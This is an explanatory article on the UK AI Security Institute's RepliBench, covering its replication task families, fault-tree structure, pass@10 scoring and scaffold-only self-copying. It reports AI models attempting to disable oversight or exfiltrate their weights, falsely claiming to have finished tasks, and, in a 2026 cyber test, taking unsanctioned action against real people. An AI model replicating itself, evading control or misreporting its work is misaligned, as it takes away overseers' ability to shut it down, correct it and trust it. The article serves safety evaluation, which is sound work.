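# RepliBench: its task families, pass thresholds and frontier model results

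## What RepliBench is and why it was built

RepliBench tests the skills an AI system would need to make working copies of itself on other computers across the internet without human help, an ability researchers call autonomous replication. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the benchmark in April 2025. It has 20 task families, each a group of related tasks that test one skill. None of the seven models AISI tested at the time could perform every component of autonomous replication. This account is based on AISI's public summaries and reports, not the full technical paper.

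### What there is to copy

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to find the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday and add the journey to her calendar. The assistant is built around a language model, which consists of files of learned numbers called model weights. Running the model takes compute, meaning computers with enough processing power, usually servers that someone rents or owns. The model only produces text, so it needs further software, called the scaffold, to connect it to the timetable and the calendar. The model and its scaffold together form an agent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses that term only for systems that complete multi-step tasks on a user's behalf as well as answering questions.

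*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how such an agent works. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal and the kinds of action available. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, here a search for Friday trains. The scaffold carries out the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back. This repeats until the model returns an answer or gets stuck. With other tools, the model could use the same loop to rent a server or move a file.

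To run a second copy of the assistant, someone has to get the weights, find and pay for another computer that can run them, install the scaffold there and keep it running. In autonomous replication, the agent does this work itself. AISI divides the work into four domains: obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto compute, and persistence, which means keeping access to the new machines.

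Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT cannot access their own weights, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, so to replicate, they would first have to obtain files that their developers protect.

### AISI and its reasons

The British government launched AISI at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023. AISI says it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Fourth progress report*. Its official page, *AI Security Institute*, now places it in the Cabinet Office and gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

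Much of AISI's work is testing. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading systems, and the government claimed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that no other government-backed AI body had a bigger testing team. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) puts replication under "Autonomous Systems", the strand on AI systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The institute runs such tests on models before and after release, so it has some chance of noticing a new ability before the public has access to the model.

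AISI built the tests because of the harm that models might cause once they could replicate on their own, though it did not think the models of April 2025 posed an immediate threat of doing so. In *RepliBench*, the blog post that introduced the benchmark, AISI described possible harms ranging from a nuisance, such as a malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. It argued for early detection because such harms "may be especially difficult to reverse". A developer can ordinarily withdraw a model with a dangerous fault because the model runs on servers the developer controls, but the developer has no such control over copies on machines it doesn't know about.

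Self-replication also makes a system's danger harder to estimate, as Kinniment and colleagues had described two years earlier. If a system can spread copies outside human control, an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years of running time. They could pay for further copies, write better scaffolds for themselves, or fine-tune themselves by training their own weights further. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage at that scale. The argument assumes that the copies survive and multiply. A copy that cannot pay for its server goes offline, so a test of copying alone would leave much of the question unanswered.

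Since then the capability has become less hypothetical. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported that, in a test by Palisade Research, an agent built on a small Qwen model had spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single prompt. Anyone trying to shut such an agent down would face four legal systems. However, The Decoder notes that the target computers had weak defences and that the researchers told the agents which machines to attack, conditions that favoured the agent.

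In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on small models, which have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that these models struggled to complete the entire self-replication process. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reported that stronger models completed it in simplified tests. RepliBench was built earlier, when researchers were still looking for the first signs of this ability.

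### Can it, and would it?

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is something a system can do, from a propensity, which is something it tends to do. An assistant that buys train tickets, for example, may be able to buy a first-class ticket but never do so unprompted. RepliBench measures capability by giving an agent a task from the chain of replication and recording whether it succeeds. It does not test whether the agent would try to replicate if left alone.

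*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a stricter definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This is hard to apply in practice because testers observe performance, and a system that doesn't really try will perform badly whatever it is able to do.

Propensities can therefore affect the results of a test meant to measure something else. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It introduces benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion, and found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks in ways that their propensities predicted. None of the four is a propensity to replicate, so the finding applies to RepliBench only by analogy, but it is a reason not to treat every failed task as proof of inability.

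In 2025 AISI justified its focus on capability by citing experiments in which models, under the right conditions, tried to disable oversight or exfiltrate themselves (copy their weights out of their developer's control). AISI inferred that the main barriers to this happening in the wild "may relate to models' capabilities, rather than their motivations". If that is right, nobody can count on models being unwilling to replicate, so it is important to track when they become able to.

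The inference is open to doubt, since researchers had set up the situations in which the models misbehaved. In December 2025 AISI reported that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's summary does not mention replication, but the incident somewhat weakens the earlier reassurance because it counts against relying on good behaviour alone.

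The definition of self-replication also varies somewhat. In the loss-of-control chapter of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI defines it as models creating new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". This definition includes a propensity to replicate unprompted, which RepliBench doesn't measure because its tasks come with instructions. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would attempt to do so spontaneously.

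### Earlier tests

The first of two earlier test sets came from the research group ARC Evals, now called METR. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave them 12 tasks. They were studying what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, an agent's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and change its approach when a strategy fails. They left the theft of weights out of the definition because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked or stolen them.

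The tasks ranged from finding a password in a filesystem to fine-tuning a model to handle longer texts. Each agent attempted each task once, making 48 runs, and a person marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The published table shows nine completed runs across four of the easiest tasks: the password search, a phone call, a Wikipedia lookup and a list of BBC headlines. No agent finished creating a Bitcoin wallet or setting up an open-source model on a rented server.

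RepliBench was meant to measure agents' ability rather than their willingness, so human overseers intervened when an agent refused a task. This mattered most in a task involving a simulated phishing email, where one agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. That agent failed the task for other reasons, including researching the wrong person.

Other agents repeated the same failing command or invented results. One agent, told to make sure its scaffold would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the scaffold down. The agent kept running because the program on the test machine was a stand-in.

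Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that could replicate should manage most or all of them. The four agents they tested failed most of the tasks, and they concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate. That conclusion applies only to those four agents. A better scaffold or some fine-tuning could produce a stronger agent from the same model, and they wrote that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

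Google DeepMind's researchers studied the same subject under the name self-proliferation. Their ten tasks include setting up an email account, installing a model, operating a Bitcoin wallet and building a product. UK Government BEIS's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the documentation for a public version of the tests, describes three ways to run them, including end-to-end, where the agent attempts the entire task. Scoring only the entire task as pass or fail would give the same zero to an agent that failed at the last step and one that never started, so the researchers also split the tasks into intermediate steps, called milestones, that a tester can score separately.

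If an agent fails a milestone in all ten unguided runs, the tests can measure how much help it needs. At each step, the agent proposes several possible actions (16 by default), and an expert sees them ranked from most to least probable and picks one that makes progress. Picking the action at position *i* counts as log₂⌈*i*(*i*+1)⌉ bits of help, so the first action counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the sixteenth as about 8.1. The total over the run indicates how much of the skill the expert supplied, so a small total suggests that the agent is close to having the skill itself.

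AISI wrote that earlier evaluations had examined some key aspects of replication, such as whether an agent could copy weights between machines or deploy a basic successor agent, but had left a wider range of the necessary skills untested. Partial tests can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. An agent that copies files easily but cannot pay for a server would look too dangerous if tested only on copying, while one that fails only at a task replication does not strictly require would look too safe.

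With RepliBench, AISI tried to work out what replication as a whole requires and test each requirement. One of the benchmark's four domains is extracting the weights, which ARC Evals had set aside. AISI stated in its research agenda that it believed the benchmark to be the most comprehensive treatment of the risk, which is a claim about breadth. The benchmark has no end-to-end test in which a single agent must complete every step of replication in one run.

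## How replication is divided into four capabilities and twenty task families

AISI used a modified form of fault tree analysis to break replication into parts it could test separately. Engineers use fault tree analysis to work out how a system such as a reactor or a rocket might fail.

### How a fault tree works

Fault tree analysis grew out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s, according to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). This is NASA's update of the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a guide for the nuclear industry.

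An analyst starts with the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and asks what would have to happen for it to occur. The analyst repeats the question for each answer until the answers are simple enough to assess directly. Vesely and colleagues compare this to Sherlock Holmes working back from the evidence to the events behind the crime.

Logical gates connect each event to the events below it. An AND gate means that the upper event happens only if everything below it happens. In one of the handbook's examples, a plant with two diesel generators and a battery loses all its on-site direct-current power only if both generators and the battery fail. An OR gate means that the upper event happens if any one of the events below it happens. For example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test. The analyst can then split the human error into more specific causes,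 such as forgetting to reopen the valve after the last test or closing it by accident during maintenance.

To prevent the top event, an engineer has to prevent only one of the events below an AND gate, but all of the events below an OR gate. With an AND gate, for example, a working battery keeps the power on even when both generators are down.

NASA's handbook has a small tree with both kinds of gate. Component D fails if A fails and at least one of B and C also fails. With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, that is:

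D = A · (B + C)

The failure occurs if A and B both fail, or if A and C both fail. An engineer can prevent it by keeping A working, or by keeping both B and C working. Stamatelatos and colleagues call a tree of such preventive conditions a success tree, and an analyst can turn any fault tree into one.

A fault tree covers only what its analyst thought to include. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, an analyst considers faults with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and ignores rarer ones, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Engineers then add backups, so that two independent faults have to coincide before the system fails, and the calculated probability of failure drops to about 1 in a million. But the ignored faults still have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated. A tree of what replication requires has the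 same weakness if it leaves out a way to replicate.

### From one outcome to four domains

RepliBench divides the ability of an AI agent to replicate across the internet without human help into four domains: obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto compute, and persistence. AISI defines two of them broadly. Obtaining resources can mean acquiring either money or compute, and persistence includes staying out of human control for extended periods as well as keeping access to the new machines.

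An AND gate joins the four capabilities because an agent needs all of them to replicate. For example, an agent that can do everything except obtain its own weights has nothing to install on the server it has rented.

AISI divided each domain further until it reached skills it could test directly. These skills are the 20 leaves of the tree, and each became a task family. AISI's blog post does not give the gates below the four domains or explain how AISI modified the standard method.

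A small tree, based on AISI's task descriptions but not AISI's own, shows why the lower gates matter. Suppose an agent needs to rent one server. It has to open an account with a cloud provider (A) and pay. It could pay through a bank, which would require it to pass a "know your customer" (KYC) check (B), the identity check that a financial service makes before opening an account. Or it could pay in cryptocurrency, from a wallet with money in it (C). Renting the server then requires A · (B + C), which has the same shape as NASA's example.

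In this tree, an agent that can open cloud accounts and send cryptocurrency but fails every identity check still gets its server, because it can pay in cryptocurrency instead of through a bank. If no suitable provider took cryptocurrency, the same failure would stop it. An agent that could not open a cloud account would get no server in either case. How much a failed task family matters therefore depends on whether the agent has another way to get the same result.

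AISI describes the resources domain in terms of money *or* compute, so either might be enough. An agent with free use of a server, for example, would not need money, at least at first. Yet AISI treats every task as necessary when it sums up the benchmark, saying that models that cannot perform all the tasks likely cannot replicate "under the model we are considering", meaning its own breakdown of what replication requires.

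### The task families AISI has described

AISI's blog post describes five of the 20 families.

| Task family | Domain | What the agent has to achieve | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Signup | Obtaining resources | Open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers | The sign-up includes simulated email and text-message verification |
| Weight Exfiltration | Obtaining weights | Copy a set of model weights to another server | Security measures of various strengths protect the weights, including encryption |
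| Pass KYC Check | Obtaining resources | Get through a simple identity check | The check calls for a selfie and a matching ID, and the agent has neither |
| Recursive Replication | Replicating onto compute | Create and deploy working copies of itself across a network of machines | Each copy has to be able to do the same task |
| Command & Control | Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | The system has to work across several machines and match a fixed specification |

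A person can open an account in a few minutes by moving between a browser, an inbox and a phone. An agent has to do the same through its tools, keeping track of a half-finished form while it fetches a verification code from somewhere else.

The difficulty of Weight Exfiltration depends on the strength of the defences. AISI varied that strength, so the family can measure how much protection it takes to stop a given model. Success against weak protection would reveal little about whether the model could get past a well-defended developer's security.

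AISI included the KYC family because passing such checks would give a rogue agent access to the traditional financial system. The test uses a simple check, so even passing it would leave some doubt about whether the agent could pass a bank's checks.

In Recursive Replication, a copy consists of a running set of model weights and a working script that runs the agent. The copy must also be able to do the same task, which separates an agent that could spread from one that can only install a program. If the copies could not copy themselves, the original would have to make every new one, and shutting down the original would end the growth.

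"Command and control" is a computer security term for the means of directing many machines at once. The agent in this family works from a specification, so the task tests whether it can build a system someone else has designed, but not whether it would come up with a suitable design itself. Building the system is only part of persistence as AISI defines it, which also includes staying out of human control for extended periods.

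AISI mentions several other tasks without saying which families they belong to. These include creating a bitcoin wallet and sending a payment from it, navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a server of the right size, and persuading simulated people to hand over money.

The blog post does not name or describe the other 15 families, or show how the 20 families divide among the four domains. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, though that may not be the reason here. The division affects how to interpret the number of families passed. If one domain has eight families and another has two, a model could add more to its total by doing well in the larger domain, even though replication requires both.

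### Conflicting counts and labels

AISI's blog post gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the main text and 86 in the caption of the first figure, without explaining the difference. TakeoverBench, an outside website that tracks benchmarks of dangerous AI abilities, also gives 86.

Both counts cover 20 families, which AISI also calls "evaluations". A family averages a little over three tasks by one count and a little over four by the other. The discrepancy does not affect results such as the number of families a model passed, but it would affect an average over individual tasks, because it is unclear which tasks it would include.

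The names of the domains also changed. In April 2025, AISI listed "obtaining resources" as a domain that covered both money and compute, although a caption in the same post referred to "obtaining compute". The chart of domain scores in the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the labels "obtain weights", "obtain compute", "replicate onto compute" and "persist onto compute". The text beside the chart mentions "obtaining compute and money", but AISI does not say whether "obtain compute" on the chart includes money-making tasks such as persuading simulated people to pay.

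The later report also based its chart of progress over time on only 11 of the 20 families. AISI says these cover all four domains but does not list them. A score for "obtaining resources" from April 2025 and one for "obtain compute" from December may therefore come from different tasks, and any difference between them could be due to the choice of tasks as well as to better models.

### When the weights are already public

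The four domains suit a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights secret. They fit an open-weight model such as Qwen less well, because an agent built on it can download another set of weights without getting past any defences.

In fault tree analysis, Vesely and colleagues use a house-shaped symbol for an event that analysts normally expect to happen. Obtaining the weights of an open-weight model is such an event. One of the four conditions under the AND gate therefore holds from the start, and whether the agent can replicate depends on the other three.

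The Weight Exfiltration family still measures whether an open-weight model could take weights that someone is protecting. That skill would be dangerous if the model used it against a commercial developer, but the model does not need it to copy itself, so failing these tasks would not be evidence that it cannot replicate.

This matters for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which AISI scored open-weight and closed-weight models on the same 11 families and plotted them on one chart. Some of these families test whether a model can obtain weights, so an open-weight model that did badly on them would look further from replication than it was. Kinniment and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by excluding the theft of weights from their definition. Readers can make the same correction to RepliBench results by ignoring the weights domain, if AISI publishes the model's score for each domain.

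Open-weight models also limit how long keeping a commercial model's weights secret can prevent replication. Using external data, AISI put the general gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months in late 2025. The lower figure comes from an index of benchmark scores and the higher one from METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete. Neither measures replication, but if open models catch up on replication skills at a similar rate, an agent that could do every step except stealing its own weights would soon be matched by an agent whose weights are already public.

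### When the agent copies only its scaffold

An agent can also copy itself without moving any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could work with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. A small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. For its reasoning, the agent sends requests to a language model on a company's servers. To make a copy, the agent puts the text files on another server and starts the scaffold there. The copy can then send its requests to the same hosted model.

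The post gives a harmless example in which a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her cloud provider account to set up a server and starts the copy there. By morning she has two agents with the same personality and apparent goals.

By the post's estimate, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about 1 terabyte. Even an agent with extra notes and a long history would probably need no more than 1 megabyte of text, a millionth as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text would upload in about a second, while the weights would take more than nine days.

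An agent that copies only its scaffold and sends requests to a hosted model doesn't need the skills tested in RepliBench's weights domain. Replicating onto compute is also easier, because the new server only has to run the scaffold. The agent still needs resources, since someone has to pay for the server and the model requests, although according to the post, free servers exist and a user may have given the agent a way to pay. It also faces a new obstacle to persistence, because the company that hosts the model can refuse its requests. The post's author expects such refusals to be a powerful way to stop early versions, while only a few companies have models good enough to run them, but a weaker one once open models catch up.

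To include this case, AISI's tree would need to replace "obtain the weights" with a broader condition, that the agent has a model to run on. An OR gate below this condition would let the agent meet it with either the weights or access to a hosted model.

According to a note its author later added to *Personality Self-Replicators*, RepliBench had already covered scaffold-only replication under the label "API only". (An API lets one program send requests to another.) AISI's blog post does not mention it. A former AISI contributor to the benchmark commented under the LessWrong post that the team had separated the theft of weights from replication itself and from getting compute and money. The contributor also recalled failing to persuade colleagues to include much discussion of scaffold-only replication, though AISI did a fair amount of analysis internally. This is one contributor's recollection,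 but it fits the emphasis on weights in AISI's published summary.

AISI tested the domains separately, so some of its results are still useful for assessing scaffold-only replication. A scaffold-only replicator would also need to open accounts and obtain servers, which RepliBench tests. The Recursive Replication results are less informative because each copy in that family has to run a set of model weights. An agent could fail at that and still be able to copy a few text files and start a program.

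The LessWrong author proposes separate tests for this kind of agent. They would check whether it could set up and fund a hosting account, get itself running there and keep going for a week, and whether it would then make more copies. The author considers the danger smaller than that of a model copying its own weights, and compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, with agents running scams and using up other people's computing power. But the author expects such agents to arrive sooner, because spreading this way takes less skill. If so, a low score on the parts of RepliBench that involve weights would give no reassurance about the first agents likely to spread.

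### Simulated services and the live internet

AISI ran all the RepliBench tasks in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Where possible, it also replaced outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, with simulated versions. The blog post does not list the exceptions, if any.

The tasks show why AISI would want to use simulations. An agent that passed the KYC family on the live internet would have deceived a real financial service. An agent that succeeded at Recursive Replication outside a sandbox might leave running copies for the testers to track down. In a simulation, nobody outside the test loses money, and the testers can delete everything afterwards. Simulated services also make comparisons easier, because testers can give two models the same sign-up page a year apart, while a real provider might redesign its page between tests.

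Simulation makes the tasks less realistic. AISI calls them simplified versions of real-world actions, and in December 2025 it wrote that several of the capabilities were improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". A real cloud provider may have staff looking for suspicious accounts, which a simulation lacks unless the testers add them. AISI also notes that controlled tests may not reflect practical obstacles such as delays, costs and difficulty getting different systems to work together. An agent that passes a simulated task may therefore still fail at the real one. Simulation can also make a model look less capable than it is, because some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to finish the task.

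AISI names end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future research, but says they are hard to build because real systems are complex. Its ControlArena project simulates the environment inside an AI laboratory, including realistic security measures. This would make the tests more realistic without exposing anyone outside them to risk.

In its cyber tests, AISI instead let agents use the open internet, as a human attacker could, to make the tests more realistic. The incident mentioned earlier, in which agents targeted real people and organisations, happened in one of these tests in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models, with agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came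 in one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs were by Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43.

These rates do not apply to RepliBench, which is a different test, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards for the challenge. But nobody had told those agents to target outsiders. A version of RepliBench on the live internet would instruct agents to acquire money and install copies of themselves on other machines, so even an agent that followed its instructions exactly could cause harm.

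## How a run is scored and what the 50% threshold means

AISI counts a model as passing a RepliBench task family if its pass@10 score is above 50%. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds, so a model can fail most of its attempts and still pass.

### From prompt to score

UK AISI built all the RepliBench tasks with Inspect, its open-source software for testing AI models. For a task such as AWS Signup, the tester supplies a prompt with instructions, any files the agent needs, and a scorer, which is code that checks the result. Inspect then sets up the sandbox. According to *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, a task can use several sandboxed machines, so the agent could work on one while another ran the simulated cloud provider.

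The model runs outside the sandbox, and Inspect passes its commands in and the output back. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes restrictions that testers can place on the agent's tools, its access to the computer that hosts the sandbox, and its connections to other systems, including the internet.

An attempt ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit, but AISI's blog post doesn't give a limit for RepliBench. Such a limit mattered when US AISI (2024), AISI's American counterpart, tested OpenAI's o1 on a set of hacking puzzles. It stopped each attempt after 100 messages, and o1 kept solving puzzles late in its runs, after the other models had largely levelled off.

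The scorer then checks the result. Inspect's scorers can read files and run commands inside the sandbox, so a scorer for AWS Signup could look for the new account in the simulated provider's records. This would be more reliable than relying on the agent's own report, since AISI found that models sometimes claimed to have completed a task without doing anything. The blog post does not describe the checks AISI used.

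AISI has published more about scoring in its cyber tests. In a joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe tasks in which the agent has to find a random string hidden in a computer system. Software can score these tasks by checking whether the agent submitted the right string. In some runs, the agent found the string but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. AISI staff identified these runs by hand and counted them as correct. It is not clear from the blog post whether anyone reviewed RepliBench runs in the same way.

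The tester then repeats the task. Inspect gives each run its own sandbox, so an account left half-finished in one run cannot affect another. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists several ways to combine the runs into one score. Inspect averages them by default, but a tester can instead choose pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, or the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. These methods can give very different scores for the same runs.

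AISI's blog post and *Frontier AI Trends Report* leave several details of RepliBench's scoring open.

| Detail | What AISI has said in these two publications |
|---|---|
| Test environment | Inspect, in a sandbox, with simulated services where possible |
| Measure | Pass@10 in April 2025, average success rate in December 2025 |
| Passing line | Pass@10 above 50% |
| Attempts per task | Ten in December 2025, not given for April |
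| Method of calculating pass@10 | Not given |
| Method of combining tasks into a family score | Not given |
| Limit on the length of an attempt | Not given |
| How the scorers check results | Not given |

### How to calculate pass@10

The simplest way to estimate pass@10 is to make ten attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck, especially if the agent rarely succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced what is now the standard estimator. The model it tested, which writes short computer programs, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100.

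Their method is to make more attempts than *k* and then consider every group of *k* attempts that the tester could have drawn from them. With *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded, the estimate for one task is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of groups of *k* attempts with no success, and subtracting this from 1 gives the share with at least one.

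Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts and succeeds twice. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 attempts, and 43,758 of these contain only failures. That is about 24%, so the estimated pass@10 is about 76%.

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@10 directly from the observed success rate gives answers that are too low on average over many repeated experiments. For example, two successes in 20 attempts is a success rate of 10%, so the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which gives a pass@10 of 65%. This would be correct if the agent's true success rate were exactly 10%, but the 20 attempts only provide an estimate of that rate. Overestimating the rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so the errors don't cancel out. The standard estimator doesn't have this bias.

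*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives two conditions for using the estimator. The attempts must be independent, and *n* must be reasonably large relative to *k*. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

AISI may have made far fewer attempts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives ten attempts per task as the default for its results, and US AISI also made ten attempts at each hacking puzzle. With exactly ten attempts, there is only one group of ten to choose, so the estimated pass@10 for a task is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% if none did.

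If AISI scored RepliBench this way, the result for a single task would be the same whether the threshold were 10%, 50% or 90%. The threshold would matter only for a family score that averaged several tasks. With 20 attempts, it would also matter for single tasks, because one success gives a pass@10 of exactly 50%, which is not enough to pass, while two give 76%.

The RepliBench blog post also does not give the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures worked better for large values of *k*, because more varied attempts made it more likely that at least one would be right. In their 2024 tests, US AISI and UK AISI generally used a temperature of 1.

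### How often an agent has to succeed

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. This reaches 50% when *p* is about 6.7%, or one success in 15 attempts. The chance that all ten attempts succeed is p¹⁰, which reaches 50% only when *p* is about 93.3%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
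|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 40% | practically 0% |
| 6.7% | 50% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 65% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 93.3% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Pass@10 separates agents that almost never succeed from those that sometimes do. Any success rate above 50% scores almost 100%, so the metric is poor at showing whether an agent succeeds sometimes or nearly always.

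Results from other tests show that pass@10 can hide large differences in how often a model succeeds. In US AISI's test, o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that no other model solved. It succeeded in 10% of its attempts at one, 30% at another and 100% at the third, but all three counted as solved under pass@10. On a small set of tasks in the same report, o1 and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a pass@10 score of 60%, although o1 succeeded in 60% of individual attempts and the older Claude model in only 13%.

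More recently, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It reported that the model completed the whole attack in three attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The model's pass@10 on the whole attack would be 100%, its average success rate is 30%, and it would fail a test that required success on all ten attempts. Readers can work out whichever measure they need because AISI published the number of successful attempts, which the RepliBench blog post doesn't include.

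AISI introduced its April 2025 results by writing that the latest models could "reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks", then gave the number of families in which the best model had a pass@10 above 50%. The models may have been reliable at some tasks, but a pass@10 above 50% doesn't show it, because an agent that fails 14 out of 15 attempts would have a pass@10 of about 50%.

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI measured performance by the average success rate over ten attempts, which is stricter than pass@10. It reported that two models scored over 60% on 11 of the RepliBench families by this measure. Converting between the two measures requires the results for each task. A model that succeeded in 60% of its attempts at every task would have an average of 60% and a pass@10 close to 100%, while one that always succeeded at 60% of the tasks and never at the rest would score 60%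 on both.

### When one success is enough

Pass@10 suits a task like renting a server because failed attempts have little consequence for the agent. If it makes a mistake in the provider's form and nobody notices, it can start again. After nine failures and one success it has a server, just as it would if it had succeeded the first time.

The agent also has to know which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of *k* attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, one version of their model produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of problems. When they submitted only the program the model rated most probable, they solved 44.5%. An agent renting a server has something close to an oracle, because it can usually see whether the server is running, but it may have no way to tell whether its new copy has escaped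 notice.

Failures matter much more if someone detects them. If a developer detects a failed attempt to copy its model's weights, it can cut off the agent's access, and there may be no second attempt. The relevant figure is then the success rate on the first attempt, which could be as low as 7% for an agent that passes the family. For example, UK AISI reported that during the 2026 incident in its cyber tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who spotted the code and refused it.

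Many real tasks probably fall between these cases. Suppose an agent has a 6.7% chance of success per attempt and up to ten attempts, but has to stop once someone notices a failure. Its overall chance of success is 50% if no failure is ever noticed, about 34% if each failure has a one in ten chance of being noticed, about 13% if that chance is one in two, and 6.7% if every failure is noticed. A pass@10 score is therefore most informative alongside an estimate of how likely failures are to be noticed.

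Requiring every attempt to succeed is appropriate when an agent has to do something repeatedly without failing. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions*, the documentation for a testing tool, says this measure answers the question "can I rely on this in production?" Its example is an agent that succeeds 80% of the time but has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. An agent would need this kind of reliability to renew the payment on its only server every month, but not to start copies on ten servers if one surviving copy was enough to start more.

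The choice of ten attempts is also somewhat arbitrary. An agent that could make 100 attempts unnoticed would need a success rate of only about 0.7% per attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. US AISI acknowledged a similar problem with its hacking puzzles and suggested choosing the number of attempts more systematically, for example by comparing costs. The threat an attacker poses depends partly on how many attempts they can afford.

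Real attempts also may not be independent. An agent that has failed to open an account may remember what went wrong and do better the next time, or the provider might make the next attempt harder. Ten separate sandbox runs capture neither effect, because each run starts fresh.

### The hardest variants

AISI also counts the families in which a model has a pass@10 above 50% on the hardest variant. The best model in April 2025 passed nine families on this measure, instead of 15.

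The two counts can differ in a family like Weight Exfiltration, where the defences vary in strength. Suppose such a family has three tasks, with weak, medium and strong protection, and an agent has a pass@10 of 100% on the first two and 0% on the third. Its average is 67%, so it passes the family but fails the hardest variant. A reader who saw only the family result might conclude that the agent could get past strong protection when it had never done so.

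This example assumes that AISI averages the tasks in a family. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* says that Inspect first combines the repeated attempts at each task and then combines the results across tasks. That is consistent with averaging, but AISI doesn't say that it calculated RepliBench's family scores this way. If it did, the number of easy tasks in a family would affect the score. Adding two more tasks with weak protection would raise the agent's average to 80% even if its abilities stayed the same.

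The count for the hardest variants does not have this problem, and it is usually the better guide to how a model would perform in more realistic conditions. But the real task could be harder than the hardest variant AISI built. AISI also does not say how many families have more than one level of difficulty. In a family with only one, the hardest variant would be the whole family, so the two results would be the same.

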